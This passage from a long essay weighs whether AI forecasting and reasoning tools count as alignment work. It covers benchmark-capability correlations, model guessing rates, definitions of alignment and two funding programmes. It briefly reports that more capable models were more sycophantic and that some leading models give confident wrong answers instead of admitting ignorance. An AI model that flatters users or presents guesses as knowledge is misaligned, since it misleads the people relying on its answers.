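| B | 50 | 60 | −0.5 | 52 | 55% |
| C | 60 | 40 | −1.0 | 55 | 15% |
| D | 70 | 70 | 1.0 | 70 | 80% |
| E | 80 | 80 | 2.0 | 78 | 30% |

Both benchmarks have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of about 14.1. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average in maths and 0.71 below in reading. With two positively correlated benchmarks, the first principal component always weights them equally, at 1/√2 each, so A's capability score is −2.12/√2, or −1.5. In this example the component accounts for 85% of the variation in the scores.

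With no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The quiz and the capability score rank the models in the same order except that B and C are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For admitting ignorance, Σd² is 16 and the correlation is 0.2. A company could probably raise its quiz score by building a bigger model, but nothing in the table suggests that a bigger model would admit ignorance more often.

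### Results for truthfulness, calibration and oversight

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 26 chat models, such as Llama-3 70B, all of which have long been superseded. The first component accounted for about 71% of the variation across twelve capability benchmarks. These benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

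Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, had an 81.2% correlation with general capability. By this measure, a test that many researchers used to study truthfulness and deception correlated with capability about as strongly as an ordinary capability benchmark. The correlation was lower but still high, at 69.7%, for base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants.

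For calibration, the result depended on the measure. Across models answering the same set of exam questions, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A narrower measure, root-mean-square calibration error, looks only at calibration and had a correlation of just 20.1%. With answers grouped by stated confidence, the Brier score splits into a calibration term and a second term:

Brier score = average of (share right − confidence)² + average of share right × (1 − share right)

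The second term shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly, whether or not its confidence is well calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 95% of the time and always assigns 99% confidence scores better, at about 0.05. When a new model beats an old one on Brier score, it may only be answering more questions correctly.

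This isn't a defect in a forecasting tool, because users want forecasts to be informed as well as calibrated. But it suggests that much of the improvement will come from general progress in AI, without help from specialists in reasoning tools.

If a high correlation with capability disqualifies work as alignment research, critics of reasoning tools must also reject much of what alignment researchers were already doing. Ren and colleagues tested GPQA and QuALITY because researchers use both in experiments on scalable oversight. The correlation with capability was 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. It was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two common measures of how well models satisfy human preferences.

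Ren and colleagues came close to drawing that conclusion when they wrote that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capability. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured how well models answered exam questions on their own. An oversight experiment measures whether a method helps a weaker judge reach the right answer. A hard exam can be a good setting for that experiment even if scores on it track capability.

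Sycophancy, by contrast, had a correlation of −66.8% with general capabilities, meaning that more capable models were more inclined to repeat back the answer a user preferred. Scaling up made the problem worse for that generation of models, so researchers working on it were doing something that general progress was not doing for them. The difference from TruthfulQA is useful for anyone choosing a project, since both measures sound like tests of truthful AI.

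### What a correlation leaves open

The capabilities objection combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that general progress will produce the tools' benefits anyway, which a high correlation between forecasting and general capability scores would support. The second is that building the tools speeds up dangerous AI. A correlation across finished models can't establish this, because it doesn't show the effect of training a particular model to forecast better. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on forecasting, leave another copy as it was, and compare the two on tests of strategy, persuasion and AI research. If only the forecasts improved, the second claim would be much weaker, even if forecasting and capability scores rose together across the industry. Ren and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and their study included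 no forecasting benchmark.

A team that builds software around existing models can adapt the method into a simpler check. It can keep the model fixed and measure how much the software adds, then keep the software fixed and substitute a newer model. If the new model alone does as well as the old model with the software, general progress has overtaken the project. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers who agree to hold the model constant tend to stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular, because a better model easily raises the score.

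Later work has found the relation between safety and capability harder to summarise. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In a small panel of models, those that did better on one of two benchmarks did worse on the other, but this pattern disappeared with 18 models. The typical correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and the first component of the scores accounted for 48.7% of the variation, so the auditors did not infer a general "safety" factor. One benchmark pointed the opposite way from the capability tests along that component, but this reversed when the auditors left out Meta's models. These findings do not directly concern forecasting or truthfulness, but they show the risk of drawing conclusions from a few models, particularly when several come from one developer.

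### How often the leading models guess

That warning applies to the most relevant recent figures, which come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and allows a model to say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

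hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is in effect a guessing rate, the share of questions the model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right. The figures below combine two late-October reports by Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the announcement of a new version of its general capability index (2026).

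| Model | Capability index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

The top three models are within two points of one another on the index, but two of them guess more than four times as often as the third. The newest OpenAI models guess even more often. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

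The difference is large for someone who can't check the answers. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, and doesn't fully answer the other 37. Opus 5.5's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 48, which implies about 65 right and 17 wrong. It gets more right than Carbon, but about one in five of its definite answers is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's.

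These figures disprove the idea that the most capable models will all stop guessing on their own, but they can't show how guessing and capability are related in general. If a low guessing rate is the safety measure, the Spearman correlation between capability and safety across the four models in the table is about −0.3, which would suggest that more capable models guess more. Removing Argon changes the correlation to about 0.9, which would suggest the opposite. The four models also come from only three companies, each of which may train all its models to treat uncertainty in a similar way.

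The capability score also depends partly on guessing, because Artificial Analysis gives the avoidance of wrong answers a 5% weight in the index. If that component is simply 100 minus the guessing rate, it adds about two points more to Carbon's score than to Opus 5.5's, which is more than Carbon's whole lead. The score depends on the choice of benchmarks too. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on the previous version of the index. A month later, they were seven points apart on the new version.

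A low guessing rate is also easy to achieve if a model doesn't have to be useful. One that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking from 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, ranked first with a rate of 1%. Google's two models show a milder trade-off. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon but guessed more often on the rest.

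The capabilities objection has some force against a project to raise a model's general accuracy, which companies are already pursuing. It has less force against work that gets a model to admit what it doesn't know, because equally capable models from different companies vary widely in how often they do so. But Google reached a low rate of failing to do so with its commercial models, and customers will pay for reliable answers. An outside project would have to show that it could get other companies to do the same sooner than they otherwise would.

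### Three definitions of alignment

The civic-technology objection depends partly on what alignment means. The best-known narrow definition comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In his example, a human assistant who buys apples because they wrongly believe their employer wants apples has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

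On this definition, a tool that corrects people's beliefs doesn't align any AI system. A minister with an excellent forecaster may make better decisions about AI, but the AI systems she regulates are no more inclined to do what their operators want. Even making an AI adviser more accurate doesn't count as alignment if the adviser was already trying to help.

Christiano has also used a much broader definition. *AI alignment topics*, his note describing the work he wanted to fund, defined alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". The work also had to advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general, and to address existential risk from irreversible, unintended effects on society's trajectory rather than short-term problems. A forecasting or fact-checking tool might qualify, but its builders would have to explain how it prevents a lasting mistake, not just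 how it makes today's news more accurate.

Curtis, Iyer and colleagues take a third view in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2024), treating AI systems as parts of larger systems that include people and institutions. Their fifteen proposals include experiments on which forms of deliberation produce robust agreement, language-model tools that reduce polarisation, tests of models for deception and power-seeking, and explanations that help people supervise AI. They also suggest that deliberation platforms could borrow the bridging algorithm behind Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on the social network X.

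| Project | Narrow: the AI tries to do what its operator wants | Broad: AI robustly advances human interests, with Christiano's two conditions | Sociotechnical AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker for public posts | No | Only if it helps prevent an irreversible mistake | Probably, since it resembles the proposed tools against polarisation |
| Forecaster | No | Only if it serves decisions about existential risk and adds little general capability | Possibly, though the agenda doesn't propose one |
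| Evaluation of a model's honesty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight aid | Yes, if it helps people catch or correct AI that isn't trying to do what they want | Yes | Yes |

Whether the fact-checker and the forecaster count as alignment work depends on the definition, and these are also the tools the general public would be most likely to use. An honesty evaluation or an oversight aid counts under all three, so a critic who wants alignment researchers to stay within the narrow definition can still support part of the field.

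The table classifies whole projects, but a single product can contain both kinds of work. A company might train its fact-checker, deliberately or not, to be lenient with claims that favour the company. Getting the fact-checker to report what it finds is an alignment problem even on the narrow definition, while designing the page that shows readers the verdict is not.

Honesty evaluations also need more care than the table suggests. A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. The guessing rate doesn't separate dishonesty from error. A model might give a wrong answer because it is confident and mistaken, or it might produce a plausible answer even though its internal activity indicates that it lacks the knowledge. Only the second is dishonest, and researchers can't identify it without evidence of what the model internally represents as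 true, such as the output of a lie detector that reads its internal activity. A test that only counts errors is closer to capabilities research.

Supporters can cite the agenda by Curtis and colleagues as evidence that a number of safety researchers consider work on deliberation tools worthwhile, but not as proof that it is alignment research. The agenda calls its proposals AI safety, but it describes some evaluations as being of interest from both "sociotechnical and alignment perspectives", which implies that the two are distinct. The proposals also came out of conversations among people who already wanted these groups to work together, and the organisers left out ideas that attracted little support. The agenda doesn't compare the value of this work with that of technical alignment.

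### Whether the label matters

If the dispute were only about a word, supporters could concede it and carry on, as some nearly have. One reader of Douglas's proposal suggested that its real subject was good civic infrastructure, and that starting from AI meant choosing the tool before the job. Douglas strongly agreed, and added that the best version might have to give people direct influence and power as well as aids to reasoning. Much useful work, such as preventing the theft of AI models and negotiating treaties, is not alignment research on the narrow definition, and few people concerned with AI risk would dismiss it for that reason.

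Christiano had a more substantial reason for keeping his definition narrow. He thought a broader one would include many problems that were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques. How urgent those problems are depends on the threat model. His point about techniques is right for public deliberation but wrong for oversight aids, where the central problem is how someone can judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

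Labels can also affect which work gets funded. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. They also say researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants. A forecasting start-up could benefit from this just as a large laboratory could. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. That would help a funder assess a model-training project, but not a citizens' assembly, which has no benchmark score.

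### Skills and access that others lack

A more practical reply to both objections is that the name of the field matters less than who can do the work. Alignment researchers should consider building tools that nobody else could build, and should leave other tools to civic technologists or ordinary software companies that could build them equally well.

The comparison has to include what each person would otherwise be doing. Suppose an alignment researcher could build a public fact-checker in 8 months and an honesty evaluation in 6, while a civic technologist would need 10 months for the fact-checker and 30 for the evaluation. The researcher is faster at both, but the two projects take 16 months of work in total if the researcher builds the evaluation and the technologist builds the fact-checker, and 38 if they swap. So an alignment researcher can be good at building reasoning tools and still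 have a better use for their time.

Some of the most valuable skills for building these tools come from outside alignment research. Curtis and colleagues cite a review of research on deliberation in which most studies suggested that good facilitation was essential for reducing polarisation. Someone with years of experience running difficult public meetings probably knows more about facilitation than a neural network researcher does. Measuring how often models guess doesn't seem to need an alignment researcher either, since a commercial benchmarking firm does it with a set of questions and a scoring rule.

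Alignment researchers have a clearer advantage when the user can't check the answer and the model might have reasons to mislead. They have studied how to break a hard judgment into pieces that a person can verify, and how to tell whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. An official reading a company's risk report needs this kind of help. Finnveden recommends experiments on which kinds of arguments lead people to the truth. These would use the same skills, so a researcher could take them up without leaving the field.

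The same division of labour applies to money, except that paying a facilitator to run a citizens' assembly takes nobody away from alignment research, though it may use money that could have funded that research. So even if alignment researchers should work on something else, a safety funder may still be right to support the tools. The objection would count against the funding only if more valuable alignment projects lacked money, or if the grants drew researchers out of the field.

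In a piece published by Forethought, Finnveden predicts that when AI first becomes able to transform the economy, the leading AI companies and governments will be far better placed than anyone else to speed up work on reasoning tools, because they will have the most advanced models and algorithms. An employee of such a company may be able to test a forecaster on an unreleased model, or change how a model is trained so that it guesses less. This access is separate from skill and depends on where people work rather than on their field, so a product engineer at the company may have it, while an alignment researcher at a university usually doesn't. Insiders may be the only people who can build the best version of a tool that helps people judge AI companies, but an official who wants to know whether a company's models are safe has good reason to prefer a tool that the company didn't make.

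## Two funding programmes: the Future of Life Foundation fellowship and Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund

Two organisations offered funding for work on reasoning tools in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new organisations, paid people to spend twelve weeks on prototypes through a programme announced in *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* (2025). Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, issued a *Request for Proposals* offering millions of dollars from its forecasting fund for work on AI forecasting and sound reasoning. Nineteen days after the application deadline, it announced that it was winding down the fund.

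### Twelve weeks to build a prototype

FLF wrote that the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk". It reasoned, much as Douglas did, that AI may change the world so quickly that leaders misread the situation or fail to agree on what to do. It thought tools that help people follow events and act together could calm races between developers, stop cliques from exploiting less organised groups, and prevent catastrophic misjudgments. FLF also thought clear thinking would matter whether AI takes off gradually or suddenly. That is probably true, but a prototype needs time to find users, and Douglas accepted that a very fast takeoff would defeat his strategy. FLF's claim that the fellowship could be decisive therefore seems to depend on either a slower transition or tools that only a few powerful people need to adopt.

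The fellowship ran from July 14 to October 3, 2025. FLF offered each fellow a stipend of $25,000–$50,000, a place in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, and guidance from people in related fields. It described the format as somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows would look for useful applications, plan how to develop them, build prototypes, and present the results to possible funders, including FLF. FLF was open to funding further work by some fellows or helping them launch an organisation.

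The fellowship is a fairly cheap way to try many ideas. Ten fellows would cost $250,000–$500,000 in stipends, within the range Coefficient Giving expected to pay for a single typical project. But twelve weeks is only long enough to show that a tool runs, not that it helps a ministry make better decisions.

FLF also advertised the fellowship without mentioning existential risk. Its short job posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers from anywhere in the world to work on "AI tools for coordination and epistemics". Someone who cared about public debate but had no view about AI takeover could apply. That makes sense if FLF wanted to recruit good product designers, and it means the fellowship probably took fewer people away from alignment research than a programme open only to alignment researchers would have.

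### What became of the fellowship

Fellows worked on varied projects, including AI-written notes that correct misleading social media posts. By late February 2026, a reader of Forethought's newsletter had looked at the fellows' presentations and asked whether more fellowships were coming. The reader was told that FLF was considering more but was "currently uncertain", and that several projects from 2025 were continuing, some with FLF's support. Another reader, who wanted to see a concrete project on AI scenario planning, got a link to one called Deep Future. FLF doesn't appear to have held a second round in 2026.

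Several projects continued after the summer, which is a modestly good sign because many prototypes don't. But a project can continue because its first funder keeps paying for it. Stronger evidence would be an outside customer or a second funder taking over the cost, or people using the tool to make a decision they would otherwise have got wrong. The reply didn't include project names or user numbers.

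The same reader had asked Forethought which models the projects ran on, and worried that people would not trust them. Even if a tool was fair, half the public might think it leaned left and the other half that it leaned right. The reader suggested building a separate language model for all the projects and opening all its training data to inspection. That would cost far more than a fellowship, and people could inspect the same documents and still disagree about whether the selection was fair. Forethought replied that developers would discover some problems as they went along and could fix them by changing the model or the prompt. It added that tests of "epistemic virtue", such as resistance to flattery, would help.

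FLF has also continued to look for people through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, where FLF researcher Oliver Sourbut offers to supervise projects. His profile, *Oliver Sourbut*, lists methods for sharing information more reliably, support for high-stakes negotiations, earlier warning of dangerous developments, and laws for a society full of autonomous AI systems. He calls the design space "huge and very undertapped", but warns that language models applied naively to foresight will at best reinforce existing assumptions or produce "non-insights".

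Critics have a better case against using places in AI safety training programmes for this work than against the fellowship, because a place that goes to someone building negotiation software might otherwise have gone to someone studying deceptive models. But Sourbut usually wants people who are very familiar with making software for the reasoning projects, and some of them would probably not have done much technical alignment work. How much alignment research loses depends on who would otherwise have taken the place.

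### What Coefficient Giving asked for

Coefficient Giving planned to give $8–10 million to proposals it received by February 6, 2026. It expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $1 million and to last six months to two years. The budget could have paid for eight to 100 grants of that size. Nonprofits, companies and individuals could all apply, but Coefficient Giving held companies and individuals to a higher standard.

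The larger of the two areas was AI for forecasts that give a probability and require judgment because there is no large set of structured data to answer the question from. For example, analysts can't extrapolate the chance of a nuclear war from past nuclear wars. Coefficient wanted systems that answer such questions directly and tools that support forecasting in other ways, such as question decomposition, which splits a vague question like "What will be the overall effect of this law?" into several smaller questions that somebody can check later.

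It wanted forecasts that were relevant as well as accurate, and gave the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. That news might be important, but it gives most people no reason to act differently. A conditional forecast, such as what emissions would be if a government introduced a certain carbon tax, is more useful to someone deciding whether to introduce it.

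The second area, AI for sound reasoning, was broader, and Coefficient was less sure of it. It wanted tools such as fact-checkers, fact-tracers that follow a claim back to its original source, and programs that read a debate and propose bets the two sides could make. It also wanted research on when models reason well. Researchers might measure whether people are better informed after talking to a model, whether a model changes its answer when someone rewords the question, or whether it can explain its own output. If a model said it judged a safety report weak because the report relied on too few tests, researchers could test that explanation by editing the report to include many more and seeing whether the judgment changed. If it didn't, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

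Coefficient expected AI companies to compete on broad ability, particularly on tasks that are profitable and easy to measure, and wanted to fund work they might neglect. It thought companies would reduce obvious factual errors and invented citations on their own, because customers dislike such mistakes, but that subtler biases might survive because they don't hurt sales. Its clearest example was sycophancy, which the market may reward because mild flattery tends to please users.

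That distinction is sensible, but Coefficient's prediction that the market would fix obvious errors looks only partly right. The high guessing rates of OpenAI's newest models show that a company can sell a model without fixing such errors. These errors may still need outside attention, at least at some companies.

The forecasting half fits the test of neglect less well. Coefficient cited evidence that forecasts improve steadily as developers train models with more computing power, and thought leading models might match the best human forecasters before 2030 without special training. If so, a grant for a more accurate forecaster mainly makes it available sooner, as in the earlier example of a tool released six months sooner. There is a stronger case that question decomposition and links to real decisions are neglected, because greater accuracy alone doesn't help a minister decide which questions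 to ask.

### The answer to the capabilities worry

Coefficient Giving said its grants could speed up dangerous AI by producing useful training data or by giving companies a new benchmark to compete on. It concluded that the net effect was more likely to be good, because the funding was modest and the projects concerned particular tasks instead of basic improvements to models. It also expected the tools to help make AI transparent, calibrated and truthful, and said the call avoided rewarding abilities that could enable autonomous action or deception.

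The programme's small size limits both the harm and the good it can do. If each dollar did slightly more for dangerous capabilities than for safety, the programme would still be a mistake, though a small one. A small grant can also have a large effect. Coefficient hoped that public tests of truthfulness and similar qualities would start a "race to the top" among developers. If it expects a test that costs a few hundred thousand dollars to get several companies to work on honesty, it can't rule out that a forecasting benchmark at the same cost would get them to work on strategic prediction.

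Whether the grants would improve models themselves depends on the project. A fact-tracer, for example, can be ordinary software built around an existing model. But Coefficient also invited researchers to generate large sets of forecasting questions, partly to train AI forecasters, and said applicants would look stronger if their training method had already worked on a similar task. Finnveden, who had substantial input into Coefficient's call, had recommended such questions as a training signal for judgment, but the same data could also make a model a better strategist.

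The table sorts some of the call's examples by these two routes. The last column is a judgment about the likely effect, since nobody has measured it.

| Project | What a grantee would produce | Likely help to general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Question generation for AI forecasters | Many questions with outcomes that a program can score | Substantial if developers train on them |
| Fact-tracer | Software that follows a claim to its source | Little, since it mostly uses existing search and reading skills |
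| Sycophancy test | A public score for each model | Little, since a model can stop flattering people without becoming abler |
| Explanation test | Evidence of whether a model's stated reasons affect its answers | Little, though developers might train models to pass it |
| Argument analyser | Criticisms of a text and ways to strengthen it | Some, including skill at persuasion |

The third reason, that the work favours truthfulness, is strongest for sound-reasoning projects such as research on sycophancy. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy was worse in the more capable models they tested. The reason is weaker for forecasting accuracy, because Coefficient defined accuracy by scores that, like the Brier score, improve when a model knows more. A grantee could therefore satisfy the funder without making a model more honest about what it didn't know.

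Restricting the call to helpful uses also offers less protection against misuse than it seems to, because the funder can't control who uses the results once they are public. An argument analyser that suggests how to strengthen a minister's case would do the same for a propagandist. A system that detects misleading text could help someone train another system to write misleading text that escapes detection. These are reasons to review each project's outputs before publication, and perhaps to keep some datasets private, but they aren't strong reasons to reject the whole programme.

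Coefficient's conclusion is therefore plausible for tests of sycophancy, framing and explanations, and for software that connects forecasts to decisions, but it is much less certain for training better forecasters. Oddly, Coefficient expected to fund more projects in forecasting than in sound reasoning, because its vision for forecasting was clearer.

### The fund closes

Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications to its Forecasting Fund on February 7, 2026, and announced on February 25 that it was winding the fund down. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer than it had originally announced. It had told applicants to expect a first response within six to eight weeks, so some must have learned about the closure before they got that response.

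The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It plans to keep the old fund's page up until the end of 2026 as a record. It gave no reason for the closure in either notice and didn't say where to send future proposals for fact-checkers or tests of sound reasoning, though a fund for AI risk could presumably consider them.

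Coefficient kept making forecasting grants, so the closure doesn't show that it had decided forecasting was useless. It may have wanted forecasting projects to compete directly with other work on AI risk, or it may have had an internal reason unrelated to results. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, welcomed the change for the first reason. Forecasting proposals mainly compete with each other when they have their own fund, but in a general fund for AI risk they also compete with alignment research.

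### The case against paying for forecasting

The best-known public attack on this spending, Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), appeared shortly after the fund closed. Abramovitch wrote that he had been ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and had made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, which uses real money. He said he would gain status if people thought forecasting was important, but he thought effective altruists should stop funding it.

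He first objected that supporters who ask how forecasting could improve decisions are starting with a tool they like and looking for a problem, as blockchain enthusiasts did. He thought they should start with a problem and ask which tool would solve it. He estimated that effective altruists had spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and argued that after that much money, supporters should be able to name important decisions it had improved. Supporters of other causes could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or to roughly 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, but he argued that forecasting had no comparable results.

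He also thought the money had gone to the wrong things. If forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly pay forecasting teams to answer important questions, or subsidise markets on those questions. Instead, much of the money paid for platforms and software, although commercial markets were growing quickly without help from donors. He suspected that forecasting survived because it had become part of the community's culture and was fun, since people could spend an evening moving a market from 57% to 53% and feel that they had improved the world's knowledge.

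Abramovitch's total is uncertain. A forecaster from the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, replied that the centre had not received the millions he attributed to it, and Abramovitch agreed to correct the post. Another commenter thought that about $10 million a year of funding for AI and the long-term future went to forecasting, but only by counting projects such as METR, which most people would call AI evaluation. A third reported that Coefficient's fund alone had granted $15.9 million in 2025.

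A reply on LessWrong, *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, put Coefficient's spending at about $50 million over close to a decade. It gave this as $10 million a year, but the total works out to a little over $5 million a year. If that total and the 2025 figure are both right, nearly a third of the money went out in 2025, and many of those grants have had little time to produce results. This weakens the demand for visible gains from the 2025 grants, but not from the earlier ones.

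The comparison with hens and malaria has another problem. As one commenter pointed out, most of the money for forecasting came from funders focused on AI and the long-term future, so it wouldn't otherwise have bought bed nets and would more likely have gone to other work on AI risk. Another commenter noticed that Abramovitch's list of successes included legislation on AI but no advance in technical AI safety. Anyone who rejects forecasting because no one can name a catastrophe it prevented would have to hold alignment research to the same standard, which it would have trouble meeting.

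### Replies from people who forecast for a living

The fullest reply came from Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he founded with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. Tetlock's research identified "superforecasters", people who predict world events unusually well. In *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*, Rosenberg (2026) disclosed his interest, agreed with many of the criticisms, and wrote that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it.

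Rosenberg nevertheless claimed that it had affected important decisions. He said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards to require as models become more dangerous, and had advised senior US national security officials. He couldn't make most of the details public, which is reasonable for an adviser, but outsiders can't tell whether a forecast changed a decision or an official read it and did what they had already planned.

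In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that models would soon reach the top scores on most existing AI benchmarks. The results also showed that progress on those benchmarks explained little of the disagreement about AI's effects. Rosenberg wrote that these results partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and that Coefficient cited the tournament when it did so. This is evidence that a forecast can redirect money, but it is weaker evidence of demand for forecasts, because Coefficient already funded forecasting and had commissioned research from FRI.

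Forecasts can also influence decisions without improving them. A commenter told Rosenberg that the tournament's superforecasters had put the chance of human extinction from AI at only 1%, which the commenter considered ludicrous. The commenter feared that such forecasters had made companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work for companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree. That agreement is reassuring only if the two groups aren't making the same mistake. Elsewhere in the post, he conceded that both groups had often underestimated AI progress, and said that FRI was trying to find out which forecasters deserve more trust on that subject.

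On costs, Rosenberg compared FRI with think tanks and with research groups that publish data for anyone to use, whose benefits are widely spread and hard to measure. Since governments and donors spend billions on AI policy, he thought a small fraction was worth spending to get a clearer view of the facts. Spending $50 million on forecasting would pay for itself if it made $5 billion of other spending 1% more effective, but nobody has shown that it does. Rosenberg was also disappointed by most attempts to measure what think tanks achieve.

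He had a stronger answer to the claim that commercial markets make donations unnecessary. Suppose a market puts the chance of some catastrophe by 2035 at 2%, and a trader thinks the real chance is 1%. To bet against it, she would pay about 98 cents now for a dollar in nine years, a total return of about 2%. She can earn far more elsewhere, so the price may stay wrong. Traders also have little reason to explain their forecasts, because doing so gives away their advantage. Rosenberg added that markets have no good way to estimate a policy's effects, and that in FRI's experience officials often find such estimates the most useful. A philanthropist would have most reason to pay for these forecasts.

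The LessWrong reply, *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, also defended the platforms. It compared paying for Metaculus and Manifold to paying for Wikipedia instead of hiring teams to write encyclopedia articles. Tens of thousands of people read the sites each day, and anyone can ask a question for free. The comparison supports the early funding that got the platforms started better than it supports further grants, and the writer agreed that tens of millions more would probably not bring a great return. The reply also argued that better forecasts would help the Democrats spend money on the closest races, which is less convincing because Republicans can read the same forecasts.

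### The value of making a forecast

In the discussion of Abramovitch's post, Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, said forecasts can help researchers decide how many people an experiment needs. That number is proportional to 1 / (expected effect size)². By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 400 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but about 1,600 to detect an effect of 0.1. If an optimistic researcher expects 0.2 and a group of forecasters expects 0.1, listening to the forecasters could keep her from running an experiment too small to detect the effect reliably.

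Abramovitch had suggested in the thread that people could ask three smart friends. Vivalt answered that this is forecasting too, and that research had improved it. In her work, averaging several people's predictions cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and as few as five people were enough for much of that benefit. Other adjustments cut the remaining error by about another 60%, for a total reduction of about 84%. These are large gains for little effort, but they come from predictions about social science experiments and may not carry over to forecasts about a new weapon or an AI takeover.

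More accuracy is worth paying for only when it could change a decision. Suppose a government can spend $2 million on a safeguard that would prevent a $40 million loss. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%. Moving a forecast from 63% to 65%, or even from 10% to 60%, doesn't change the decision. Correcting it from 3% to 8% does, and if 8% is right, the expected gain is 0.08 × $40 million − $2 million, or $1.2 million. A small improvement near the threshold can be worth more than a large one far from it, and a Brier score averaged over hundreds of questions doesn't show the difference.

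A related point came in reply to Abramovitch from a staff member of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, who knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one and doubted that further spending on precision was worthwhile. Founders Pledge had nonetheless made a large grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed before the grant saw accurate forecasts as something like a side effect. They valued the work that goes into a forecast: writing a precise question, finding where colleagues disagree, and breaking the problem into parts.

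If the main benefit comes from people doing that work, an AI forecaster that takes a question and returns a probability such as 12% gives the think tank an answer without most of the benefit. It may also leave the staff with less practice than before. A tool that helped them write better questions, or showed two analysts where their estimates differ, would preserve more of the benefit. Coefficient's call allowed for both kinds of tool.

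### Who wants the tools

Many people want to build reasoning tools. Cosmos Institute, another funder in the field, reported in *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* that it had received hundreds of applications for a single round and backed more than 100 projects since the programme began. Grantees get 90 days to make a prototype. One winner was building a program that tests claims for researchers, and another wanted to make an AI system that doesn't flatter its users but is still enjoyable to talk to. This makes it harder to call the field empty, at least for early prototypes.

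Larger grants are scarcer. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* offered $4.5–5.5 million a year across four areas, only one of which covered the automation of research and forecasting. An even split would give that area $1.1–1.4 million a year, far less than Coefficient had planned to spend on its single call. When the Forecasting Fund closed, teams with a working prototype and no obvious way to make money may therefore have lost one of their best chances of funding.

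Grant applications are poor evidence that officials want the tools, because they come from builders who want funding. The best evidence of user demand in this dispute is for help from people rather than software. The Swift Centre earns most of its income from organisations that pay for help with their own decisions, and its forecaster reported advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Coefficient Giving counted evidence of demand from high-stakes decision-makers in a proposal's favour but did not require it. FLF's fellows had only a summer to find a problem, build something and look for people who needed it.

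Vivalt is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in her field, which would test the link that Abramovitch thinks is missing. Coefficient could also learn from its budget cut, because some of the proposals it received were probably good enough to fund under the original plan but not under the reduced one. If most of those teams have built their tools with other funding by 2028, the grants would have made less difference than supporters hoped. If those tools don't exist by then and the funded ones have found users, the case for funding such tools would be much stronger.

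## AI forecasters

Supporters of AI forecasters claim that the systems forecast well, that people forecast better with their help, and that institutions make better decisions when they have the forecasts. A contest between forecasters can support only the first of these claims, which has by far the best evidence.

### From a question to a probability

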